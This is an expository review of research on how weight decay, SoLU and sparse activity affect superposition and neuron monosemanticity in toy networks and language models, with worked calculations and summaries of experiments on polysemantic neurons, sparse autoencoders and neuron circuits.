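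Decay on the output weights should have the opposite effect, at least without the extra LayerNorm. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) are equally long, so they need equally large input weights. But SoLU leaves the first 3.79 times as long as the second, so the spread-out feature needs output weights 3.79 times as large to have the same effect. The L2 penalty on those weights is about 14 times as high, which strengthens the incentive to concentrate the feature. The extra LayerNorm largely removes this difference for features that occur alone, because it restores the spread-out feature's length.

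Researchers could test the prediction by training SoLU models with decay on W₁ only, W₂ only, both, and neither, with and without the extra LayerNorm. They would need to treat biases and gains the same way each time. If the derivation is right, decay on W₁ should reduce the largest softmax share on a typical token, and reduce it more when the biases and gains also decay.

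## What experiments with weight decay have found

The most direct evidence on weight decay and monosemantic neurons comes from small networks in which decay acted only on the biases. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, made 30–50% of the neurons in such networks monosemantic without noticeably raising the loss. But the monosemanticity came mostly from the neurons' negative starting biases, and slower decay often gave better results.

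Weight decay has had mixed effects. It reduced superposition in a toy model but also raised the loss, and it made more units active in a recurrent language model.

### A task with known features

Language models come with no list of features to check neurons against, so Jermyn and colleagues made up the features. Each training example was a list of 512 numbers, one for each feature. Each feature was present with probability 1/64, at a random strength between 0 and 1, so examples contained eight features on average.

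A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 numbers into 64, and the network had to recover the original list. It multiplied the 64 inputs by a weight matrix, added biases, applied ReLU in a layer of 1,024 neurons, and multiplied the result by a second matrix. The network is an MLP layer without the residual stream around it.

To score a neuron, the researchers presented each feature alone at full strength and recorded the neuron's activation:

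r = (largest activation) / (sum of the activations for all 512 features)

A neuron that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. The researchers called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, meaning its responses to all other features added up to less than about 0.1% of its strongest response. They say the exact threshold is arbitrary, but many neurons scored almost exactly 1.

This test is much stricter than reading top dataset examples, because even weak responses count against a neuron. Its weakness is that it presents features one at a time, while the network normally receives several at once. In one of the networks, a neuron that represented a feature by itself stayed inactive until the feature's strength passed about 0.4. Interference from a single other feature would rarely reach that level, but interference from eight features can add up.

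In a rough calculation, even the best linear method of reading 512 features from 64 dimensions has interference with a typical size of about 0.19 per example. If the interference is roughly normally distributed, it exceeds 0.4 on about 2% of examples, while the feature itself exceeds 0.4 on only about 0.9%. A neuron with a perfect score could therefore be active more often because of chance combinations of other features than because of its own feature, although most of these activations would be weak.

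### Starting with negative biases

Jermyn and colleagues first trained networks without decay that differed only in learning rate. All reached the same loss, but higher learning rates produced many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The neurons for the other 4 features scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

Minimizing the loss therefore did not favor the readable networks. The researchers tentatively believe that the two kinds of network are separate minima, with no path of constant loss between them. Their evidence is that the number of monosemantic neurons usually stabilized late in training. It would probably have kept drifting if such a path existed.

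The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias is useful here because it keeps a neuron inactive when its input is weak and probably comes from interference.

The researchers used this pattern to steer training. They lowered every initial bias by 1, so the biases started near −1. The rest of a neuron's pre-activation was typically no larger than about 1/8 at this stage, so no neuron was active. Because an inactive ReLU neuron gets no gradient from the loss, the network couldn't learn.

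Jermyn and colleagues solved this problem by applying weight decay to the biases alone. The decay gradually raised the biases towards zero until some neurons became active and the gradient from the loss took over. They switched decay off for the second half of training so that the final networks would be minima of the loss without the decay penalty.

With this procedure, 30–50% of the neurons became monosemantic, as long as the starting bias was below about −1/8. The networks had twice as many neurons as features, so this is 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neuron per feature. Their loss was comparable to that of networks trained in the ordinary way. The procedure worked at both high and low learning rates, and when some features were much more common than others.

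GeLU networks became monosemantic too, but they needed a starting bias close to −1 and small initial weights. The researchers also tried SoLU. It behaved so differently that they stopped testing it, and they report no clear results. Their work therefore doesn't show whether negative biases and SoLU would help or hinder each other.

### The neurons that stayed polysemantic

In the standard setup, each network trained with negative biases had exactly 65 neurons with positive biases, and these were highly polysemantic. The number of such neurons increased with the number of input dimensions, from 33 with 32 dimensions to 130 with 128.

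Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together compute an almost linear function that slightly raises the output for each feature in proportion to its apparent strength. This improves the network's estimates because a weak signal is probably interference but might be a real feature, so the best guess is slightly above zero. The monosemantic neurons can't make this correction because their negative biases keep them inactive when the signal is weak.

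A linear function of 64 inputs has at most 64 independent directions, so the network gains little by using many more neurons to compute it. The researchers' explanation also fits the size of the correction. Projecting 512 features onto 64 dimensions returns 64/512, or 12.5%, of each feature on average, and they measured between 9% and 16% for most features. They couldn't explain why the number of neurons used was always slightly higher than the number of inputs.

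The 65 neurons make up about 6% of the layer. Many of the neurons that failed the test had small weights and contributed little to the output, and at the highest learning rate some were almost never active. The share of monosemantic neurons therefore understates how interpretable these networks are. A researcher could explain nearly all of the output with the monosemantic neurons and one simple linear function.

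The researchers could work out how a network recovered the list only when it had many monosemantic neurons. They never did so for the most polysemantic networks, where the typical neuron responded to most of the features.

### Comparison with a penalty on activations

A more familiar way to make neurons less active is to penalize the L1 norm of their activations during training. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with several strengths of this penalty, starting from ordinary biases. The best of these networks had about as many monosemantic neurons as the network with negative starting biases, but a slightly higher loss on the task.

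An L1 penalty changes which network has the lowest total loss, so training may sacrifice some accuracy to keep activations low, whereas negative starting biases only change which minimum training reaches. The drawback of using these biases is that the result depends on the speed of decay. Decay that is too fast leads to polysemantic networks, and decay that is too slow makes training take very long. The researchers note that one could combine the two methods.

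### Why slower decay worked better

The timing matters because decay removes the negative biases that make the method work. If decay shrinks a bias by a fraction k at each step, the bias takes about 0.69/k steps to go from −0.2 to −0.1. Reducing k tenfold gives the network ten times as long to learn while its biases are in that range.

When Jermyn and colleagues made features rarer without changing the decay rate, the number of monosemantic neurons fell, because most of the negative bias had disappeared before the network learned many of the features. Slowing the decay recovered some of these neurons. The effect of rarity is a concern for language models, where many features are far rarer than any in these experiments.

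The effect was clearer on a harder task, in which networks with 2,048 neurons had to output the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative. Less decay gave more monosemantic neurons. Starting the biases at −1 no longer guaranteed a mostly monosemantic network, and the researchers also needed either a high learning rate or slow decay. The researchers suggest that the network takes longer to learn this task, so fast decay moves the biases through the useful range too soon.

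On this task, the more monosemantic networks also had a lower loss, so there was no tradeoff between interpretable neurons and good performance.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried a penalty that pulls biases towards a negative value instead of towards zero. In preliminary experiments, this gave more monosemantic neurons than starting with ordinary biases. The penalty might be less sensitive to timing, because the negative biases wouldn't fade during training.

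### Fewer neurons than features

In the main experiments, the network had twice as many neurons as features. A language model probably has far more features than neurons, so the runs with smaller layers are more relevant to it.

| Neurons, for 512 features | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
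| More than 512 | Lower |

Negative biases increased the number of monosemantic neurons even when there were too few neurons for all the features. The networks represented some features with monosemantic neurons and others with polysemantic ones, instead of dropping every feature that couldn't have its own neuron. Loss was slightly higher at 256 to 512 neurons, which suggests that monosemantic neurons make a network perform a little worse when neurons are scarce. The smallest of these layers had 32 features per neuron, and the ratio in a real language model is unknown.

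The method also fails if too many features are present at once. Monosemantic neurons became less common when the average example contained more than about 16 features, and almost none remained at around 128, twice the number of input dimensions.

Wider layers gave more monosemantic neurons but needed more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by removing connections at random before training. Even moderate removal raised the loss so much that ordinary layers performed better for the same amount of computation.

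### Decay on weights can make more units active

Jermyn and colleagues found that weight decay works against negative biases. Something similar happened with negative weights in the event-based language models that Mukherji and colleagues trained. These are recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry an internal state forward. Each unit passes on its state only if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs exactly zero, so researchers can count the active units.

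One study trained a set of models on WikiText-2, about 2.5 million words from Wikipedia, and varied the decay on weights and biases separately. The models predicted text best with a decay setting of about 0.14. Decay on the weights affected both performance and activity more than decay on the biases did. An earlier paper on the same kind of model, *Activity Sparsity Complements Weight Sparsity for Efficient RNN Inference* (2023), reports that more decay on either the weights or the biases made activations less sparse.

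Mukherji and colleagues attribute this to the signs of the weights and biases. Training made these parameters negative on average, which kept many units below their thresholds, and weight decay pulled these parameters back towards zero.

This explanation is incomplete, because shrinking all the weights equally makes a unit with a fixed positive threshold less active. For activity to rise, decay must have reduced the weights' negative average more than the differences between them, or the thresholds must also have changed. The first seems plausible, since the differences carry information that the model depends on and the loss would tend to preserve them.

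*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) shows that activations in trained transformers are sparse in every MLP layer, in both language and vision models, and that dead neurons are not the cause. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) attributes this sparsity to weights drifting towards negative values during training. The drift depends on the activation function, the normalisation layer and the loss.

If this is right, weight decay in a transformer could switch off weak neurons, as the rebalancing theory predicts, but it could also make the remaining neurons active more often by opposing the negative drift. Experiments would be needed to determine which effect is larger. Measuring either effect wouldn't show how many features each neuron represents, and the event-based studies didn't examine that question.

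### Decay on weights and superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control superposition directly. Their network is close to the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It compresses n features into m dimensions with a matrix W and reconstructs them with the same matrix:

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Row i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The network reconstructs the feature at about full strength if the row's length is near 1, and has dropped it if the length is near 0. In the trained networks, most rows had lengths close to one of these two values, so Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its row was longer than 1/2.

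Their main sweep used 1,000 features, 10 to 100 dimensions, and decay settings from −1 to 1. Positive settings shrink each row in the usual way. Negative settings use a different rule, which pulls the length of every row towards 1. They applied neither rule to the biases.

Networks trained with more weight decay showed less superposition. They represented nearly all the features, in overlapping directions, when weight decay was negative, but only roughly as many features as there were dimensions when it was large and positive. This pattern held for many distributions of feature frequency.

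A simplified calculation shows why decay removes rare features first. Suppose a feature is present with probability p, and its row has length s. When present, its strength is a random number between 0 and 2, so its average squared strength is 4/3. The network returns s² times the true strength, and without interference or a bias the feature adds

(4/3) · p · (1 − s²)²

to the expected loss. Now add an L2 penalty of ½λs². For a short row, the loss makes s grow at a rate of 16p/3 times its length, while the penalty makes it shrink at a rate of λ times its length. The row therefore grows only if p is greater than 3λ/16. With λ = 0.01, the network drops every feature that is present in fewer than about 0.19% of examples, even if it has a dimension to spare. Liu and colleagues used a modified AdamW, so this exact threshold doesn't apply to their networks, but they also found that the common features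 were the ones that survived.

Weight decay thus reduced superposition by making the network represent fewer features. The lost features can matter a great deal together, even if each is rare. For example, if the frequency of each of the 1,000 features is inversely proportional to its rank and the network keeps only the 50 most common, the other 950 account for about 40% of all feature occurrences.

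### What less superposition did to the loss

With the same number of dimensions, m, networks with more superposition had a lower loss, and their loss fell more when dimensions were added. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the number of dimensions roughly halved it. This happens because the typical squared overlap between feature directions is also proportional to 1/m.

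With weak superposition, the loss comes mostly from features the network doesn't represent. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^1.2 and the network represents one feature per dimension, the loss should in theory be proportional to 1/m^0.2, where m is the number of dimensions. Doubling the number of dimensions then lowers the loss by only about 13%.

Liu and colleagues also studied language models from four open families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token. The overlaps between tokens' directions were roughly as large as predicted for strong superposition, and the models' losses fell with width at about the predicted rate.

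They conclude that superposition helps language models perform well, and suggest that designers should encourage it. They expect weight decay to suppress it. If they are right, a developer who used strong decay to make a model easier to interpret would give up some of its performance. But they did not vary weight decay in the language models, which had strong superposition without any special rule to lengthen the rows. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't suppress superposition much.

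The toy networks can't show whether decay makes neurons monosemantic, because their hidden layer has no activation function and therefore no true neurons. Rotating the hidden vector changes neither the output nor the lengths of the rows, so nothing encourages features to line up with single coordinates.

### Sparse autoencoders in vision transformers

*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closer to testing interpretability in a transformer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of 64 small vision transformers, which had been trained on pictures of traffic signs with a variety of training settings. Weight decay affected the autoencoders more than any other setting did.

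In a set of models that differed only in weight decay, the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) switched sharply from reusing the same few features to using a diverse set when weight decay rose above around 0.01. Across all 64 models, SAEs with more monosemantic features and fewer features that never activated also tended to preserve more of the original model's performance when their output replaced the activations in deep layers.

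These are features of the SAE, not neurons of the vision transformer. An SAE can find a monosemantic feature in a direction that mixes hundreds of neurons, so every neuron could still be polysemantic.

Weight decay could also change an SAE's behaviour just by changing the size of the activations. Many SAEs minimise the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on their features. Doubling the activations multiplies the error by four but the penalty by two, so the penalty becomes half as strong relative to the error. An SAE with the same settings might then use different features even if the directions in the model's activations hadn't changed. Rescaling each model's activations to a common size before training its SAE would remove this difference.

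The threshold of 0.01 is below 0.1, the usual weight decay for language models. If the threshold applied to them, most would already have enough decay to benefit, and increasing it might not help further. Small vision models trained on traffic signs are weak evidence for this, especially since the effect of a given weight decay also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

### Language models trained with different amounts of decay

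Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest relevant sweep of weight decay in language models, reported in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them by training them further on specific tasks. They mainly wanted to learn how weight decay during the initial training affects performance after fine-tuning.

The table shows which of the settings they tried worked best. "Tokens per parameter" measures how long a model trained relative to its size.

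| Model | Tokens per parameter | Decay with the lowest loss before fine-tuning | Best decay for reasoning tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the shorter runs, the best weight decay settings were several times higher than the usual 0.1, so a developer could have strengthened decay without making these models worse at predicting text. In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues studied, by contrast, less superposition always came with a higher loss. Either decay at these levels doesn't remove much superposition from a language model, or its other benefits for training offset the increase in loss.

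With longer training, weight decay could not be raised as far without increasing the loss. In the OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the loss by 0.012 nats, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss by 0.098 nats. The 0.012-nat increase is about as large as the typical difference between the SoLU and GeLU models that Elhage and colleagues compared. Han and colleagues think the best weight decay may be lower still with even longer training, but they didn't test this.

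Researchers also trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect the sentiment or topic of a text from a layer's output. The probes were generally more accurate for models trained with more weight decay, so information about these properties was easier to extract from those models. But a probe can use a weighted sum of all the output's coordinates, so its accuracy provides little evidence about whether individual neurons are interpretable.

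Weight decay also simplified attention. A setting of 1.0 roughly halved the effective rank (the number of independent directions used) of the matrix that determines which tokens attend to which. At 0.1, the matrix was close to full rank.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) reports a stronger effect in language models with 125 million parameters, where more decay drastically reduced the rank. Han and colleagues found much less reduction at the default setting in their larger, more modern models. An effect seen in one setup may therefore need much stronger decay to appear in another, which is also a reason to be cautious about applying the toy results elsewhere.

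The 2024 study is also unusual because it set decay separately for attention weights and MLP weights. Decay on the MLP weights generally had the larger effect on perplexity. Models trained this way would suit a study of neurons, because a researcher could change the decay on the MLP layers alone. The 2024 study was about attention and measured rank and perplexity.

### The missing experiment

Searches found no study that trained language models with different amounts of weight decay and then examined how interpretable their neurons were. This is the main gap in the evidence. The claim that weight decay makes a language model's neurons easier to interpret is based on theory, toy networks and measurements of properties other than interpretability.

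The toy experiments suggest how to design such a study. Researchers would need to vary decay on biases and weights separately, because decay on negative biases can make neurons more polysemantic, while decay on weights may reduce superposition. They would also need to vary the learning rate, which changed the number of monosemantic neurons in the toy networks even without decay. And they would have to check which features the model had lost, since dropping rare features can by itself reduce superposition.

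The table lists the existing experiments and the effect of increasing decay in each.

| Study | What decayed | What the researchers measured | Effect of more decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jermyn and colleagues, recovering features | Biases, for the first half of training | Neurons that respond to one feature | Fewer such neurons if decay was too fast, very slow training if it was too slow |
| Jermyn and colleagues, absolute values | Biases, for the first half of training | Neurons that respond to one feature | Fewer such neurons |
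| Mukherji and colleagues | Weights and biases, separately | Active units and perplexity | More active units, with the best perplexity at about 0.14 |
| Liu and colleagues | Weights | Features represented and loss | Fewer features, less superposition and higher loss |
| *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* | Parameters of vision transformers | SAE features | More diverse features above about 0.01 |
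| Han and colleagues | Parameters of language models | Loss, probes and attention rank | Usually more accurate probes, lower attention rank, and a loss that fell or rose depending on the setting |
| *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* | Attention and MLP weights, separately | Perplexity and attention rank | Lower attention rank, with the best perplexity at about 0.1 for attention weights |

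## Why sparse activity does not guarantee one feature per neuron

SoLU and weight decay might each leave fewer neurons active on a given token. Bricken and colleagues concluded in 2023 that sparser activity doesn't also leave each neuron with a single feature, although researchers had hoped it would. They trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time. This removed superposition, but many of the neurons were still polysemantic.

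The researchers originally expected a fully monosemantic language model to be possible, but with a much higher loss. Even a model too poor for practical use would have helped their research. After these experiments, they no longer believed architectural changes could make a model fully monosemantic. They describe the experiments only briefly and without figures, so their case depends mostly on a small worked example.

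### Why a shared neuron can give a lower loss

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The example has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by its own token. The loss is about 0.82 if the neuron fires for one feature and 0.69 if it fires for two.

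The difference is larger with eight features. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model can predict A's token with certainty when the neuron is on. When the neuron is off, the model can only divide its prediction evenly among the other seven tokens, for a loss of ln 7. This happens seven times out of eight, so the average loss is 1.70. If the neuron fires for four features, the model always has four tokens to choose from, and the loss is ln 4, or 1.39. For a neuron that fires for k features, the loss is

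(k/8) ln k + ((8 − k)/8) ln(8 − k)

The table compares this with the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each token's predicted probability and its outcome (1 for the correct token and 0 for the others).

| Features the neuron fires for | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 |

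Cross-entropy is lower when a neuron fires for four features instead of one because the neuron's state narrows down the next token more. A neuron that fires for one feature is usually off, which rules out only one token. A neuron that fires for four features rules out half the tokens whether it is on or off. Under squared error, the advantages of the two kinds of neuron balance exactly.

The same thing happens in a layer where exactly one neuron is active at a time. Suppose it has four neurons for the eight features. The model could give three features their own neurons and use the fourth neuron for the other five, for a loss of 1.01. If each neuron instead represents two features, the loss is 0.69. Activity is equally sparse in both cases, but every neuron is polysemantic in the second.

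A neuron that fires for A and for B could be described as representing the single feature "A or B". *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) avoids this ambiguity by studying features that vary independently and don't interact in the process that generates the data. A neuron that combines such features is clearly polysemantic. The features in the example are not independent, because only one can be present. But they predict different tokens, so the model would perform better if it distinguished them.

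Bricken and colleagues add that squared error can even favour a monosemantic neuron, depending on how important each feature is. For example, suppose one feature is present 30% of the time and seven others 10% each. A neuron that fires only for the common feature gives a squared error of 0.60, against 0.68 if it also fires for two of the rare ones. Cross-entropy favours the neuron that fires for all three, with a loss of 1.28 against 1.36.

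Toy networks that reconstruct a list of numbers usually train on squared error, so they may make monosemantic neurons look easier to obtain than they would be in a language model. SAEs also train on squared error, which is why Bricken and colleagues think sparsity can prevent superposition inside an SAE even though it doesn't make the language model's neurons monosemantic.

The example depends on a shortage of neurons. With eight neurons, the model could give each feature its own and reduce the loss to zero. The example also simplifies real neurons, which can fire at different strengths. A single neuron could distinguish all eight features by firing with activation a = 1 for the first, a = 2 for the second, and so on. If the model gives token j a score of c(aj − j²/2), the correct token always has the highest score, and the loss approaches zero as c grows. Allowing different strengths makes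 sharing even more useful in this case.

### Features that share a neuron by chance

Features can also share a neuron even when there are more than enough neurons for each to have its own. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to a network's random initial weights combined with pressure to represent each feature on few neurons. An L1 penalty on activations or noise in the neurons can create this pressure.

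A preliminary report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the process in a network with n features and at least as many neurons, m. The network multiplies its input x by Wᵀ to get the neurons' values, then multiplies those values by W to reconstruct the input:

y = ReLU(WWᵀx)

Row i of W, written Wᵢ, contains the weights that connect feature i to each neuron. Every training example contains just one feature, at strength 1. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the total size of the activations.

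The squared error makes each weight in the row grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty pulls every weight towards zero at the same constant rate. Leaving out a constant factor, a weight grows only if its size is greater than

λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

With λ at 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when the row's squared length is 0.9, and rises to 0.5 when the squared length reaches 0.98. Smaller weights therefore drop out one after another until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight for it.

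Two features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2m

With 64 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 2,016 pairs and about two collisions, even though the network has 16 neurons for every feature.

About half of these collisions disappear during training. If both features' weights on the neuron have the same sign, the features interfere with each other, and at least one of them stops being represented by that neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the neuron can be positive for one feature and negative for the other. When one feature is active, the output for the other is then negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The collision causes no error, so training doesn't separate the features.

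The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/4m, or one in this example. The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results roughly matched this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest network and four in the widest.

Adding neurons can reduce polysemanticity, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of features. By this formula, a network with 10,000 features would need 25 million neurons to lower the expected number of polysemantic neurons to one.

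It is less clear how often this happens in transformers. The neurons in the toy network have no activation function, so they can take large negative values. ReLU neurons can't be negative, and GeLU neurons never fall below about −0.17, so two features couldn't easily share either kind of neuron by using opposite signs. Gated neurons, however, can take large values of either sign. The researchers also suggest that two features could share a neuron harmlessly if they occur in different contexts and the model uses the context to tell them apart.

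They used an L1 penalty because it was easy to analyse, and proposed studying whether activation functions or layer normalisation have a similar effect. SoLU would be a good candidate, since it also makes neurons compete and encourages the model to concentrate each feature on one neuron. If chance decides which neuron that is, some features could still end up on the same neuron.

In the discussion under the report, a commenter argued that the result depends on showing the network one feature at a time. If two features share a neuron with opposite signs and occur together, their activations cancel, and the network reconstructs neither. The commenter expected polysemanticity to fall, perhaps to zero, if features occurred together often enough. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test this.

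The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that Lecomte et al. established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. It also concludes that a polysemantic neuron is not enough to show superposition. One would also need to show that the features' directions are not at right angles and that the features can be recovered from the activations. Recovering more features than there are neurons would be even stronger evidence.

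The cause of polysemanticity affects what might fix it. Removing it raises the loss if it comes from a shortage of neurons, but if it comes from chance, a different course of training might remove it without raising the loss. The toy networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained at different learning rates fit the second case, since they reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a shared neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights, and continuing to train, so that each copy might take over one of the features. The paper reports no test of this idea.

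### Ordinary transformers are already sparse

Sparse activity is not enough to make neurons monosemantic, because ordinary transformers are often sparsely active and still have polysemantic neurons. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reports that in T5-Base, a Google language model with ReLU neurons, about half of the neurons were active on a typical token before training, but only about 3% afterwards, or around 90 of the 3,072 in each MLP layer on average. The densest layer averaged 12% and the sparsest 1.1%. In a vision transformer of similar size, about 6.3% of the neurons were active.

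Activity was also spread over many neurons. In T5's first layer, about 93.5% of neurons were active less than 10% of the time, but 99% were active more than 1% of the time. Larger models had a smaller percentage of neurons active, although widening a model's layers increased the number of active neurons.

The researchers then trained vision transformers on data with no useful patterns, giving every image a random label in one experiment and replacing the images with random pixels in another. The activations still became sparse. With random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Random pixels contain no edges, faces or objects, so sparse activity can develop even when there is nothing meaningful for a neuron to represent. The researchers tentatively attribute the sparsity to the way training changes the weights.

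The T5 study didn't examine what the neurons responded to. But one neuron in another language model that uses ReLU responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an activation function that outputs exact zeros doesn't prevent polysemantic neurons.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different classes share many neurons in GPT-2. For each class in several datasets, the researchers selected the 30% of neurons that responded most strongly, and they counted a neuron as polysemantic if it was selected for more than one class. The selections for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. This is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because two random selections of this size would share about 30% of their neurons, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be in both selections despite having only one meaning.

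### Polysemantic neurons in early layers

*Toy Models of Superposition* says that neurons in the first MLP layer of a language model are often extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the features in that layer. They contrast this layer with the image classifier InceptionV1, in which polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are more abstract and therefore rarer.

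In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing to test where in a language model this happens. A sparse probe can use at most k of a layer's neurons to detect a feature. If a probe with k = 1 works well, one neuron is enough to detect the feature in the test data. If the probe works well only with a larger k, the feature may be spread over several neurons.

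"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which use GeLU and have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features include the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people.

Researchers looked for neurons in the early layers that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word when it is paired with a different one. They found many neurons that seemed to do this almost perfectly. But when they ran the models on much more text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

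One of these neurons also shows how top dataset examples can mislead. It responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases. But in 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 passages would probably think the neuron had one main meaning.

The model can still recognise "social security" by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that all respond to it but otherwise respond to mostly different things. Adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

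This works well because few word pairs activate the same combination of neurons. Suppose there are 100,000 word pairs and each neuron responds to a random 1% of them. On average, 1,000 pairs activate any given neuron, 10 activate two given neurons, and only 0.1 activate three given neurons. Only one word pair can end at each position in the text, so different pairs never activate the neurons at the same time. If all pairs are equally common, each neuron is active 1% of the time, yet it responds to about 1,000 pairs. Here sparse activity helps the model use polysemantic neurons, because it keeps their responses from getting mixed up.

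Early layers seem to use superposition more than later ones, judging by their neurons' weights. Gurnee and colleagues calculated that a neuron that detects word pairs in superposition should have large input weights and a large negative bias. This combination was much more common in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers. In the toy networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained, however, negative biases were characteristic of monosemantic neurons. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive most of the time, which is useful whether the neuron represents one feature or several, so a researcher can't infer the number of features from the bias.

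In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to have a single meaning. Most of these represent the context of a whole passage, such as French text, code in the programming language Go, or US patent documents. One neuron activates on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. They suggest that context features are important enough to get dedicated neurons. Several context features can also be present at once, which makes them harder to represent in superposition than word pairs.

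To check whether the model used these neurons, the researchers set one neuron at a time to zero. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, with about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2%. The loss on text in other contexts was almost unchanged, so the neuron's effect on predictions was specific to French.

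The researchers are cautious about calling these neurons monosemantic. A very rare second feature would be almost impossible to find in a random sample of text. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, so it doesn't exactly mean "this text is French". Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the test examples to lower the score much.

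A feature that takes several neurons to detect isn't necessarily in superposition. A model might represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. A probe for the feature would need all three, even if each neuron had one clear meaning.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that superposition is important for the success of language models. They cite SoLU as an attempt to remove it, and think such attempts probably either hide superposition or make a model uncompetitive. They also suggest that changes to the early layers would have the greatest effect. SoLU helped Elhage and colleagues understand many neurons in early layers, but they rated neurons using only strong activations. Researchers could use sparse probes to test changes to these layers automatically and on a wider range of text, but they would detect only the features they thought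 to look for.

### Ordinary neurons compared with SAE features

In early 2026, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 ordinary neurons did about as well as SAE features in their test of singular and plural verbs. This challenges the expectation that, because neurons are so often polysemantic, SAE features would give a much simpler account of what a model does.

They measured Llama's choice by the score it gave to the correct form of the verb minus the score it gave to the other form. Write m for this difference. They call a set of neurons a circuit, and judge it by two numbers:

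faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m₀) / (m for the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with the circuit removed − m₀) / (m for the full model − m₀)

Removing a neuron means fixing it at its average activation, and m₀ is the difference m when every neuron is fixed at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and m₀ is 0. If the circuit alone gives an m of 3.8 and the rest of the model alone gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. The 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both measures.

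The result depended on how the researchers chose the neurons. They first used integrated gradients, a standard method that changes a neuron's activation step by step between its values on two sentences ("The parent" and "The parents") and averages the effect on m. With this method, they still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features.

They then used a method called RelP, which treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant set at the operation's current strength, and estimates a neuron's importance in one calculation instead of ten. RelP closed the gap. It improved the results for neurons a lot and for SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly, and it did not improve them for SAEs on the residual stream.

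The researchers compared the neurons with one published collection of SAEs for Llama, though they also report supporting results for two Gemma models. The Llama SAEs decomposed the output of the MLP layers, the output of attention, or the residual stream, and none had been trained on the neurons' activations. The comparison shows that researchers don't need these SAEs for this task, but an SAE trained directly on the neurons' activations might have produced a smaller circuit.

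Arora and colleagues also point out that SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, which leaves unexplained error in any analysis based on them. Training an SAE takes extra computation, which makes it difficult to follow features as a model trains. SAE features can also be polysemantic. They therefore recommend testing ordinary neurons first and comparing any new kind of SAE against them.

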